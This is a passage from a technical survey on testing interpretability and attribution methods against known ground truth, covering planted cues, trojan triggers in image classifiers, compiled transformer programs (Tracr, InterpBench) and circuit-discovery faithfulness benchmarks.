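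In a real LeNet, the researcher could run this test on the 120-neuron layer. The average activations for the five even digits differ along at most four directions, and the same is true of the odd digits. The researcher removes these eight directions and measures the fall in accuracy, with eight random directions as the baseline. Here are three hypothetical results, in percentage points of accuracy lost beyond the baseline:

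| | PKT network | Control network | Where a correct method should report digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the PKT network uses digits | 30 | 1 | PKT network only |
| Both networks use digits | 30 | 25 | Both |
| Neither network uses digits | 1 | 1 | Neither |

Under the original test, a correct method should find digits only in the PKT network. This holds only in the first case. If both networks lose a similar amount of accuracy, a method that reports digits in both is probably correct, and a large gap in cluster entropy between the networks would count against a method. If neither loses much, low cluster entropy in the PKT network would suggest redundancy.

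Accuracy could also fall because the eight directions overlap with the one that separates even from odd, so that removing them damages information any even/odd network needs. The researcher can reduce this problem by shifting each digit's activations so that their average matches the average for all digits of the same parity. This removes the differences between digits' averages within each parity but leaves the even and odd averages unchanged.

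If accuracy does not fall, the researcher still has to check that the erasure worked. Removing the differences between averages may leave other patterns that later layers can use to identify the digit, so the researcher should confirm that a more flexible probe can't find it either. Ravichander and colleagues tried to suppress linguistic properties with a different method, adversarial training, and did not fully succeed. They argue that if a network still does its task after a property is fully removed, it did not need that property, but that a fall in accuracy does not show that the property was important.

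Swapping activations between pictures, as in an interchange intervention, is less useful when both digits have the same answer. If a researcher replaces a 4's activations with those of an 8, the network should answer "even" whether or not it uses the digit's identity.

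## Mechanisms planted through the training data

It is hard to tell whether a network uses the digit to answer "even", because removing the digit from a picture also removes its evenness. A watermark in the corner of a photograph is easier to remove. If adding or removing the watermark changes a network's answers, the network depends on it, and an attribution method should highlight it. Researchers have built many test cases by planting cues like the metal token in the pneumonia X-rays.

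A network can learn to use a cue that predicts the label, but it may learn something else that works just as well. Each test therefore needs evidence that the network depends on the cue.

### Making a network depend on a cue

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of ten objects appeared 1,000 times in each of ten scenes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then removed either the object or the scene from the test pictures.

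| Test pictures | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10%, so each network depended on its own target and hardly at all on the other. An attribution method should therefore score the object's pixels higher in the object network than in the scene network. Of the seven methods tested, GradCAM and TCAV showed the largest difference. GradCAM scores coarse regions of a picture using activations in the last convolutional layer, while TCAV measures how sensitive the network's output is to a direction in activation space that represents a concept such as "dog". Guided Backpropagation gave similar scores in both networks. The ranking varied between tests: plain gradients did poorly on this one but were among the best at giving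 a pasted dog less weight than the scenery it covered.

In a second experiment, the number of scene classes with dogs varied from one to all ten. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten classes had dogs, removing the dog cut accuracy by only two points.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a network might not use such a cue at all, because the background also predicts the label. The 19-point drop partly answers this objection by showing that the network did use the dog. But the network still classified most of the pictures correctly without the dog, so how high the dog's attribution should have been is unknown. Zhou and colleagues also tested an earlier dataset in which the background perfectly predicted whether a picture showed a dog or a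 bird. A network trained on it was accurate when shown only the background, and also when shown only the animal.

An experimenter can change a dataset's labels so that only a planted feature predicts them. Suppose each picture in a two-class dataset keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the opposite one. A network that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$ the labels are random, so the original content is useless for predicting them. The experimenter then adds a watermark to every picture whose new label is positive. Apart from luck, a network can now beat 50% only by using the watermark. On 200 test pictures, the probability of reaching 95% by luck is about $10^{-44}$.

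### How much of the attribution lands on the cue

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species with random labels. The cue was a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. They then measured the share of the total attribution that fell in the region $F$ that the cue could alter:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. The region is the same for pictures without the cue, because a network can answer "negative" based on the empty corner.

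About 70% of the networks were more than 95% accurate, and for these networks the share of the scores inside the region should have been close to 100%. SHAP, which estimates a feature's contribution by including and excluding it in many combinations with others, did best of the five methods. When the region covered 40% of the picture, SHAP placed an average of 69% of the scores there, compared with 40% if the scores had been spread evenly. The methods also detected a watermark more reliably than the absence of one.

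A similar test on beer reviews produced a worse result. Zhou and colleagues labelled the reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A network with an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight, classified over 97% of the reviews correctly. The articles were its only useful evidence, but they received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

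### Measuring dependence part by part

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured what each trained network depended on instead of forcing it to use a particular cue. They rendered 50 species of artificial bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To find a part's importance, they removed it and recorded how far the network's score for the correct species fell. The 50,000 training pictures included birds with missing parts, so these test pictures were not unlike the ones used in training.

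They tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods on several measures, each scored from 0 to 1. BagNet, a network that processes small patches separately and adds up the results, had the highest average, 0.90. Every combination was weak at ranking the parts by their measured importance. Another network, ProtoPNet, explains its answers by matching patches of a picture to patches of training pictures. In a separate check, only 510 of 1,000 matches involved the same body part.

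The measured importance is an approximation because removing one of two redundant parts may have little effect, as with neurons A and C. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they measure importance as if the network processed each part separately.

### Cues that nobody suspects

In all these tests the experimenter knew where to look, but someone checking a hospital's network for shortcuts usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had put in other classes. If more than 85% switched to the cue's class, they counted the network as reliant on the cue. Normal networks had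 to stay below 10% for every cue.

When the tag was in the picture, attribution maps marked it for both reliant and normal networks. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. For plain gradients on dog photographs, the reliant network's maps scored 0.71 and the normal network's scored 0.76. A person looking at either map would suspect that the network relied on the tag, which was false for the normal network. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur.

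For pictures without the tag, most methods produced noticeably different maps for the two kinds of network. This is little help in practice, because an auditor rarely has a normal network for comparison, and maps of untagged pictures can't show where the tag would be.

In a study from the same paper, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. Participants who did not know about possible cues never clearly rejected the networks that relied on them, whichever explanations they saw. Among those who did know, only the group using TCAV rejected these networks. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, concludes that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

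Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used trojans, which are planted triggers that make a network give a chosen wrong answer. They started with a ResNet50 that could already recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then fine-tuned it on data in which a few pictures had a trigger and a false label. For each of the 12 triggers, they checked how often it produced the chosen answer on new pictures:

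| Kind of trigger | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | A smiley makes the answer "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Visual style | A jaguar-like texture makes the answer "vizsla", a dog breed | 82% to 100% |
| Natural object | A fork makes the answer "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

Most of the 16 attribution methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector on pictures that contained the patches. The researchers then tested nine methods that need no such pictures, because they generate or assemble images that push the network towards a given answer. For each method, 100 people saw the resulting images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. No method led to more than 50% correct answers on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and none worked in general for style triggers.

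*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a public competition the next year set a new record on this test, though styles remained very hard to identify. Two entries also identified all four extra triggers that the organisers had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of these entries, *TextCAVs* (2024), turns words into directions in the network's activation space and measures how sensitive an answer is to each. To find triggers automatically, it looks for concepts that affect the altered network but not a clean one, which has the same role as the control in prior-knowledge training.

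### Visible cues and informative cues

The normal networks in the tag experiment suggested that attribution methods mark whatever stands out, and a larger test supports this. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, on half of each, or on none.

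To check whether each network depended on the watermark, the researchers tested it on pictures from all three conditions. The score is the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. The first network scored 92% when the watermark was still more common on dog pictures, but 79% when it was equally common on both animals. The second scored about 89% in every condition, so only the first had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut.

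The results of five attribution methods barely reflected this difference. In all three networks, pixels in the watermark area received about twice the average attribution when a watermark was present, and about the average when it wasn't. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio of this area's attribution to the average. Whether the network had learned the watermark as a shortcut or seen it equally on both animals explained only 2% to 3%. The highest ratios came from networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

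Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels low ones. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but under some methods the watermark now lowered the attribution instead of raising it. This would be expected of methods that multiply a pixel's sensitivity by its distance from zero, because bright pixels now have smaller numbers.

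Some of these maps could be right about what the network uses and wrong only as evidence of a shortcut. A watermark that is equally common on cats and dogs carries no information about the label, but it covers part of the picture, so a network may have to detect it in order to discount it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. This possibility doesn't explain why the maps distinguish so poorly between a network that loses 13 points when the watermark stops favouring dogs and one that loses nothing. Still, the five methods did not include GradCAM or TCAV, which did best in Yang and Kim's comparison.

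Bacha and George (2025) trace each prediction back to specific regions of specific training images in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They found patch shortcuts that ordinary attribution methods missed.

### Brain scans and the choice of pretraining

Yang and Kim started with networks pretrained on ImageNet, as did Casper and colleagues, while Zhou and colleagues started from random weights. This choice could change the results if pretraining affects how well attribution methods work. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*. Their experiment is the closest of these to prior-knowledge training, because it varies what a network learned first and keeps the later task the same.

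They took two-dimensional slices from brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five artificial white spots to each, resembling lesions seen in ageing brains. All the lesions in a slice were either round or irregular, and the network had to say which. To choose the shapes, the researchers compared each lesion's area $A$ with that of a circle of the same perimeter $p$, which gives

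$$\text{compactness} = \frac{4\pi A}{p^2}$$

A circle scores 1 for roundness. Round lesions had to score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. The experimenters placed the lesions at random positions, so only shape distinguished the two classes. They also knew exactly which pixels the lesions occupied.

The networks were VGG-16s, which are larger than the VGG11 that Vu and colleagues used. Some started with weights pretrained on ImageNet, and the others with weights from a network trained on 24,924 brain slices without lesions to tell whether they came from a man or a woman. Oliveira and colleagues then trained both kinds on the lesion task. They used five settings, from training one block of convolutions to training the whole network, and froze the remaining layers. They repeated each setting with 15 random seeds and analysed only the most accurate networks.

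They scored seven attribution methods by precision. If the lesions in a slice cover $n$ pixels, the score is the share of the $n$ highest-ranked pixels that lie inside a lesion:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\text{top } n \text{ pixels} \cap \text{lesion pixels}|}{n}$$

For example, if the lesions cover 400 pixels and 300 of the 400 highest-ranked pixels fall inside them, the precision is 0.75. The comparison used 2,371 slices that all the trained networks classified correctly, so classification errors could not explain a poor map. Two edge detectors and an untrained network served as baselines.

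All but the least fine-tuned networks were more than 90% accurate, and those pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate as a group. But when only one or two blocks were fine-tuned, the ImageNet networks' attribution maps matched the lesions less well than the other group's for every method. Their maps from Deconvolution, a method related to Guided Backpropagation, often showed a regular grid over the whole brain. Maps generally improved as more blocks were fine-tuned, although for some methods they stopped improving or got slightly worse before the whole network was trainable.

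More accurate networks also tended to have better maps, which could have hidden part of the effect of pretraining. When the researchers repeated the analysis with networks of similar accuracy, those pretrained on brain scans had better maps for every method. But precision varied widely from slice to slice, so a good average is weak evidence that any one map is right.

Oliveira and colleagues suggest that ImageNet networks still contain detectors for objects such as cats and dogs, which interfere with methods that trace activity backwards through the layers. They also take the poor maps after light fine-tuning as evidence against the view that the first layers of an image network transfer well between domains. This second point is doubtful because, by their description, fine-tuning began with the block nearest the input, so it was the later layers that kept their ImageNet weights.

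Alternatively, the maps may have been partly right. The experimenters knew where the lesions were, but they did not measure how each network used them. A network may distinguish round lesions from irregular ones by their outlines alone, or use the surrounding tissue as a reference for a lesion's brightness. Accurate attributions would then include pixels outside the lesions, and the two kinds of pretraining might lead networks to use different cues. Moving or reshaping the lesions and altering the tissue around them would help determine whether the attributions were poor or the networks really used different information.

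The two pretraining tasks also differ in size as well as subject, because ImageNet has far more pictures than the brain task and 1,000 classes instead of two. The study did not include a network trained on the lesion task from random weights, so it cannot show whether pretraining on brain scans improved the maps or pretraining on ImageNet made them worse.

Clark and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, warn that bright artificial lesions like these may inflate attribution scores. This matters more for the absolute scores than for the comparison between the two kinds of pretraining, since the lesions were the same for both.

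The result complicates prior-knowledge training because earlier training can change how well an explanation method works, even when the later task and the test pictures are identical. If NeuCEPT finds clearer digits in the PKT network than in the control, part of the gap may arise because the method works better on the PKT network, rather than because the control lacks the knowledge. Vu and colleagues' digit probes help separate these two explanations.

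### From the input to the inside of the network

Researchers can seldom tell from planted data which internal parts of a network process the cue. Suppose two networks both output "dog" whenever an image contains a watermark. One detects the watermark with a single neuron, while the other spreads the information over 50 neurons that also respond to fur. Adding or removing the watermark would have the same effect on both networks' outputs, so this test would not detect the error if a method attributed the second network's response to a single neuron.

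Casper and colleagues ran into this problem when they visualised individual neurons in their altered network. They picked the ten neurons that most increased the trigger's target answer, but images of what activated these neurons helped people less than images of what activated the answer itself. They suggest that one likely reason is that several neurons recognise a trigger together. They could not check this against the planted data, which specified the trigger (a fork) and the target answer (a cicada) but not how the network should connect them.

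Weight transfer plants knowledge inside the network and leaves the pictures and labels of the posterior task unchanged. Random labels replace the original task with watermark detection, so an interpretability method could do well on the resulting network and still fail on one that recognises birds. But dependence on a watermark is easier to verify than dependence on transferred knowledge, because the experimenter only has to edit pictures.

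Planted cues could also supply known mechanisms in Vu and colleagues' sense, where the mechanism behind each prediction is a hidden label. A researcher could randomise the pictures' class labels, then add a star to one corner of half the positive pictures and a stripe to another corner of the other half. Erasing the marks would verify which one each positive prediction depends on, and NeuCEPT should then sort those predictions into two clusters. The test would work only in layers before the network merges the two marks into a single signal for "positive", and the data alone do not determine which layers those are.

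## Mechanisms written into transformer weights

When researchers plant a cue in the training data, they don't know which layers will process it. They can avoid this problem by deciding what each layer will compute before they create the network. The most direct way is to write a program and compile it into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Newer methods train the weights instead, which makes the networks look more like ordinary ones but leaves researchers less sure what the networks compute.

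### Compiling a short program

*Thinking Like Transformers*, a paper from 2021, introduced RASP, a small programming language whose instructions match the parts of a transformer. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. Some instructions change the value at each position separately, as a transformer's MLP layers do. Others move information between positions, as its attention heads do, using "select" to choose which positions to read from and "aggregate" to average the values there. *Thinking Like Transformers* also found that a task's RASP program helps predict how many heads and layers a trained transformer needs for it.

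Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into weights. (Jain and colleagues used it to make the compiled networks that they fine-tuned.) One of their examples calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input "xacx", this gives:

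| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Selected positions | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. In the compiled network the list has 14 numbers, of which twelve hold the input and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The first MLP layer writes is_x. The next attention layer computes frac_prevs by weighting all selected positions equally, which averages is_x over them. The design has to alternate between attention and MLP layers, so the network also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP layer at the end that do nothing.

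To compile a program, Tracr turns it into a graph of operations and lists every value that each variable can take. It then builds a block of weights for each operation, assigns the blocks to layers and joins them. Listing the values requires a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length, so the compiled network works only within those limits.

The program provides ground truth about both variables and components. If a method locates the calculation of the fraction in the first MLP layer, a researcher can see from the program that this is wrong.

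### Why compiled networks are unlike trained ones

Most of the weights in a compiled network are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream. Trained networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and it is one of the main reasons trained networks are hard to interpret. So a method that only reads individual dimensions would do very well on a compiled network but could fail on a trained one.

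To make their networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues froze the compiled weights and used gradient descent to train a matrix that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. For the program above, 6 dimensions worked about as well as the original 14. The compressed network dropped the letters that did not matter, and some of the other variables overlapped.

But compression can also change the mechanism. One compressed network sorted numbers almost perfectly, yet its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The original stored each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed network seemed to store it as a single quantity. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the network exactly.

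Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar", but add that a useful method might fail on these networks because it relies on properties that only trained networks have. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) argue instead, in *TracrBench*, that any method able to interpret trained transformers should also handle compiled ones. Lindner and colleagues' caution seems wiser, since some methods depend on gradients, which can behave differently in a compiled network.

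Writing the programs also takes a lot of work. Thurnherr and Scheurer assembled 121 of them, which compile to networks of up to 2.7 million parameters. They asked language models to write 101 of these programs, and the best model, GPT-4-turbo, got 57 right with up to five attempts at each. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, so the difficulty was writing in RASP. Those models were from 2024, and current ones would very likely do better.

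### Swapping one variable between two inputs

A researcher can train an ordinary transformer to behave as if it were running a program, instead of compiling the program into its weights. The training relies on interchange interventions, which replace part of a computation on one input with the same part of the computation on another input.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with addition. Suppose a program adds two-digit numbers by the school method, and one of its variables records whether to carry a one.

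1. For 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the program carries a one and answers 42.
2. For 30 + 47, the units add up to 7, so there is nothing to carry.
3. The researcher runs the program on 17 + 25 again, but sets the carry to its value from 30 + 47, which is zero. The program now answers 32.
4. The researcher runs the network on 30 + 47 and records the activations in the part that is supposed to hold the carry.
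5. The researcher runs the network on 17 + 25 and inserts the recorded activations. If that part really holds the carry, the network should also answer 32.

Mueller and colleagues use such swaps to test ideas about finished networks. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) had already turned them into a training method, interchange intervention training. The researcher first decides which part of the network will hold each variable. During training, any difference between the network's answer after a swap and the program's answer counts as an error:

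$$L_{\text{swap}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\left(P_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\right)$$

Here $P$ is the program and $N$ is the network. $P_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the program's answer to input $b$ when variable $V$ is set to its value on input $s$, and $\Pi(V)$ is the part of the network assigned to $V$. If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the program correctly predicts the effect of every such swap.

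The method needs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, but the graph doesn't have to come from RASP. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) used one for people with type 1 diabetes. According to the paper, assigning the variables to different parts of the network can change the results.

### What the stricter version adds

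A network can pass all these swaps and still use parts that have no role in the program. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, illustrate this with a program that computes $3x + 2$. For example, the network could add the outputs of three components. Component A, which is assigned to the program's variable, outputs $3x + 2$, while B and C output $x$ and $-x$, which cancel.

B and C cancel out, so the network always gives the correct answer. If a researcher replaces A's output with its value from another input $s$, the answer becomes $3s + 2$, which matches the program. But replacing B's output changes the answer to $3x + 2 + s - x$, although B is not supposed to matter. A circuit-discovery method that reported B would be right about the network, but a comparison with the program would count B as an error.

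Gupta and colleagues' stricter training also swaps the outputs of unassigned components and penalizes any resulting change from the correct answer. A third loss trains the network to answer correctly without any swaps. Gupta and colleagues call the trained networks semi-synthetic because gradient descent sets the weights but a known program constrains them.

InterpBench is a benchmark of 86 transformers trained to implement known mechanisms. For 85 of them, the mechanism came from a compiled program. The other implements a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card. For the main 16 networks, training continued until every swap in the validation data gave the right answer.

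The weights of semi-synthetic networks look much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than compiled weights do. For the program that calculates the fraction of x's, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in one layer with that of an ordinarily trained network. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the semi-synthetic one. But each semi-synthetic network still runs only one small algorithm, so it has too few features to show much superposition.

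### How far the known circuit can be trusted

In the main InterpBench networks, swapping the output of any one component outside the circuit changed the answer at most 9% of the time, and usually never. But in a network that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, setting the output of a typical component outside the circuit to zero changed the answer 75% of the time.

The strict loss permits this because it only penalises components whose output varies in a way that affects the model's output. If a component adds 5 for every input, swapping its output between inputs replaces 5 with 5. Setting its output to zero removes the 5, which later layers may depend on. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the known circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

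Their training also swapped only one unassigned component at a time. Two redundant components could pass this test, as neurons A and C did in the first section's example, because swapping just one of them leaves the output unchanged. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the components outside the circuit with their average outputs, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. Part of the drop may come from the unusual activations that so many replacements produce. For 69 networks added later, they swapped a random half of the unassigned components at once to discourage redundancy.

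The ground truth is therefore strong, but it covers only how the network responds to the kinds of swap used in training, and only for whole attention heads and MLP layers rather than individual neurons.

### Adding a program to GPT-2

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, put programs into an existing language model, GPT-2-large. They chose three tasks: checking whether brackets balance, adding whole numbers, and counting the x's in a string of x's and y's. They compiled a program for each task and then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2-large to imitate the compiled network's internal activations. The training minimised the sum of three losses:

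$$L = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{algorithm}} + L_{\text{text}}$$

The task loss penalises wrong answers. The text loss penalises changes in the model's predictions on ordinary web text, so that it keeps its general abilities. The algorithm loss compares activations layer by layer:

$$L_{\text{algorithm}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\left(1 - \cos\left(h^{i}_{\text{mapped}},\, h^{i}_{\text{compiled}}\right)\right)$$

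Here $k$ is the number of layers in the compiled network, $h^{i}_{\text{compiled}}$ is its residual stream after layer $i$, and $h^{i}_{\text{mapped}}$ is GPT-2's residual stream after a trained linear map has reduced it to the same size. The loss is zero when the two always point in the same direction. A researcher can then use the map to read the program's variables from GPT-2's activations.

The algorithm loss only makes the model encode the variables. To encourage the model to use them, Vergara-Browne and Soto intervened during training at the last layer they had aligned. They kept the part of the activations that the linear map reads and replaced the rest with activations from another example.

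The injected models were 99.9% accurate on brackets, 95.0% on addition and 99.2% on counting. Fine-tuning without the algorithm loss did slightly better, scoring at least 99.7% on each task. Neither method noticeably damaged the model's predictions on a separate text.

Vergara-Browne and Soto added noise to the bracket model's activations to test whether the model used the injected variables. Noise in the directions that encode the answer reduced accuracy much more than noise in the same number of random directions. This suggests that the model uses those directions, but any model has to represent its answer somewhere. The test provides little evidence about the earlier steps, such as counting the opening brackets. An interchange intervention on those counts would be more informative.

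The models' accuracy on unfamiliar inputs varied widely between tasks:

| Test | Within the compiled program's limits? | Injected model | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, with the last one missing | Yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets, triple length | No | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Addition, with a carry at every digit | Yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Counting, with only x's | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
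| Counting, with each y replaced by z | Yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Counting, triple length | No | 2.8% | 3.5% |

The results of the two triple-length tests differ sharply, but neither test fairly shows whether the model runs the program, because the compiled network can't handle such long inputs either. The bracket task also has only two possible answers, while in the other task long strings can contain more x's than any string in the training data.

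Replacing y with z should make no difference, because the counting program's answer doesn't depend on the y's, yet accuracy fell from 99.2% to 4.6%. The model is therefore not running the program on these strings. The bracket results are more encouraging, though they all come from a single training run. Vergara-Browne and Soto suggest that some programs may be inherently harder to learn. They point to RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP proposed in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) to describe what transformers learn easily.

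### Circuit discovery on known circuits

If researchers know a network's circuit, they can check how well circuit-discovery methods find it. Most methods score each connection, or edge, by its importance. A common measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a random edge inside the circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it. AUROC is 1 if every edge in the circuit scores higher than every edge outside it, and about 0.5 if the scores are random.

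Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their main 16 networks. ACDC works backwards from the output, testing the effect of removing each edge and discarding those that matter little. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while preserving its answers, and they used one version that masks components and another that masks edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids testing edges individually by estimating the effects from gradients:

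$$\text{effect of edge } u \to v \approx (a_u - a'_u)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of component $u$ on the original input and on a contrasting one, $a_v$ is the input to component $v$, and $m$ measures performance. The fifth method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the original and contrasting inputs.

ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. ACDC clearly beat the component version of subnetwork probing: if we drew one score at random for each method, ACDC's would be higher about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison on circuits that people had found by hand showed little difference between these two methods. Such circuits are a less reliable standard. In GPT-2, for example, Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside a well-known published circuit had larger effects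 than some inside it.

Plain EAP did poorly, but this may be partly because of how the networks were trained. Training until every swap succeeded left very small gradients, which could make EAP less accurate because it relies on gradients. It might therefore not score as low on ordinary networks.

Mueller and colleagues built a larger benchmark, MIB, mostly from ordinary language models. Because nobody knows the correct circuits in those models, they score methods by faithfulness:

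$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the whole network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced. When $f = 1$, the circuit does as well as the whole network. The final score is the average distance of $f$ from 1 across circuits of many sizes, so lower scores are better.

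They also trained one semi-synthetic network with a known circuit. Its task, the same as GPT-2's in the table below, is to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a drink to" with the right name.

| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2: distance from full faithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, applied to activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, replacing activations with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
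| EAP, replacing activations with those from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes, which compares activations without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Testing every edge individually | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Testing every edge gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 but did worse than random scores at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because the method is slow, so they had to use fewer examples, or because the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many. The two columns also come from different networks, only one of which had a known circuit. Still, the table gives little reason to assume that the method with the most faithful circuits is best at finding the true one.

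A second part of MIB tests methods for locating variables, including the carry in addition. The best method overall, distributed alignment search, looks for directions in the activations that behave like the variable under interchange interventions. For the carry in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, swapping activations along these directions produced the predicted answer at most 65% of the time. Either the method failed to find the carry, or the model doesn't add by carrying. Running the method on a network trained to carry would help distinguish between these explanations.

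*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports improvements on MIB's first circuit discovery results from combining several methods and from filtering out components with unstable effects. The competition measured these gains by faithfulness, so their value depends on whether better circuits score higher on faithfulness.

### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on ten InterpBench networks and on four tasks in transformers trained on text. For each task, they made many variants of the known or published circuit, all of the same size, by replacing some of its components or edges with others from outside the circuit.

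They then ranked the circuits by faithfulness and by behaviour. Faithfulness measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the whole network's on one set of inputs. Behaviour measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the whole network on new inputs or, for one task, how often its answer was correct. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score had the lower behaviour score.

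To measure faithfulness, they replaced the signals outside the circuit with signals from another input (resampling), with averages or with zeros. The behaviour test always used resampling. The table gives the range across tasks for pairs of variants, and the median loss in behaviour when faithfulness chose the wrong one:

| Replacement | Misranked, InterpBench | Median loss | Misranked, text-trained networks | Median loss |
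|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.7% to 16.3% | 0.5 points | 4.4% to 7.8% | 1.0 points |
| Averages | 1.1% to 21.6% | 1.5 points | 6.2% to 24.7% | 3.0 points |
| Zeros | 8.4% to 70.2% | 13.7 points | 18.6% to 53.4% | 14.1 points |

Under resampling, most of the mistakes are small, and some disagreement is natural because the two rankings measure different things. However, about a quarter of the misranked InterpBench pairs involved a loss of at least five points. With zeros, the mistakes are common and large. InterpBench networks may be especially vulnerable to zeros because their training allows components outside the circuit to make constant contributions, but the text-trained networks had the same problem.

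Faithfulness also misranked circuits produced by discovery methods. Under resampling, it misranked 2.5% to 16.2% of pairs of circuits from the same method on InterpBench, and 13.2% to 24.4% on the text-trained networks.

Geng and colleagues attribute much of this to what they call context distortion, in which replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. Suppose a component in circuit B passes on useful information only when a signal from outside B is positive. In the intact network, the signal is positive on every input, so replacing it with its value from another input does not block the component. Setting it to zero does, so B appears to fail. Circuit W relies on a cruder cue that does not need the signal, so it now scores higher than B.

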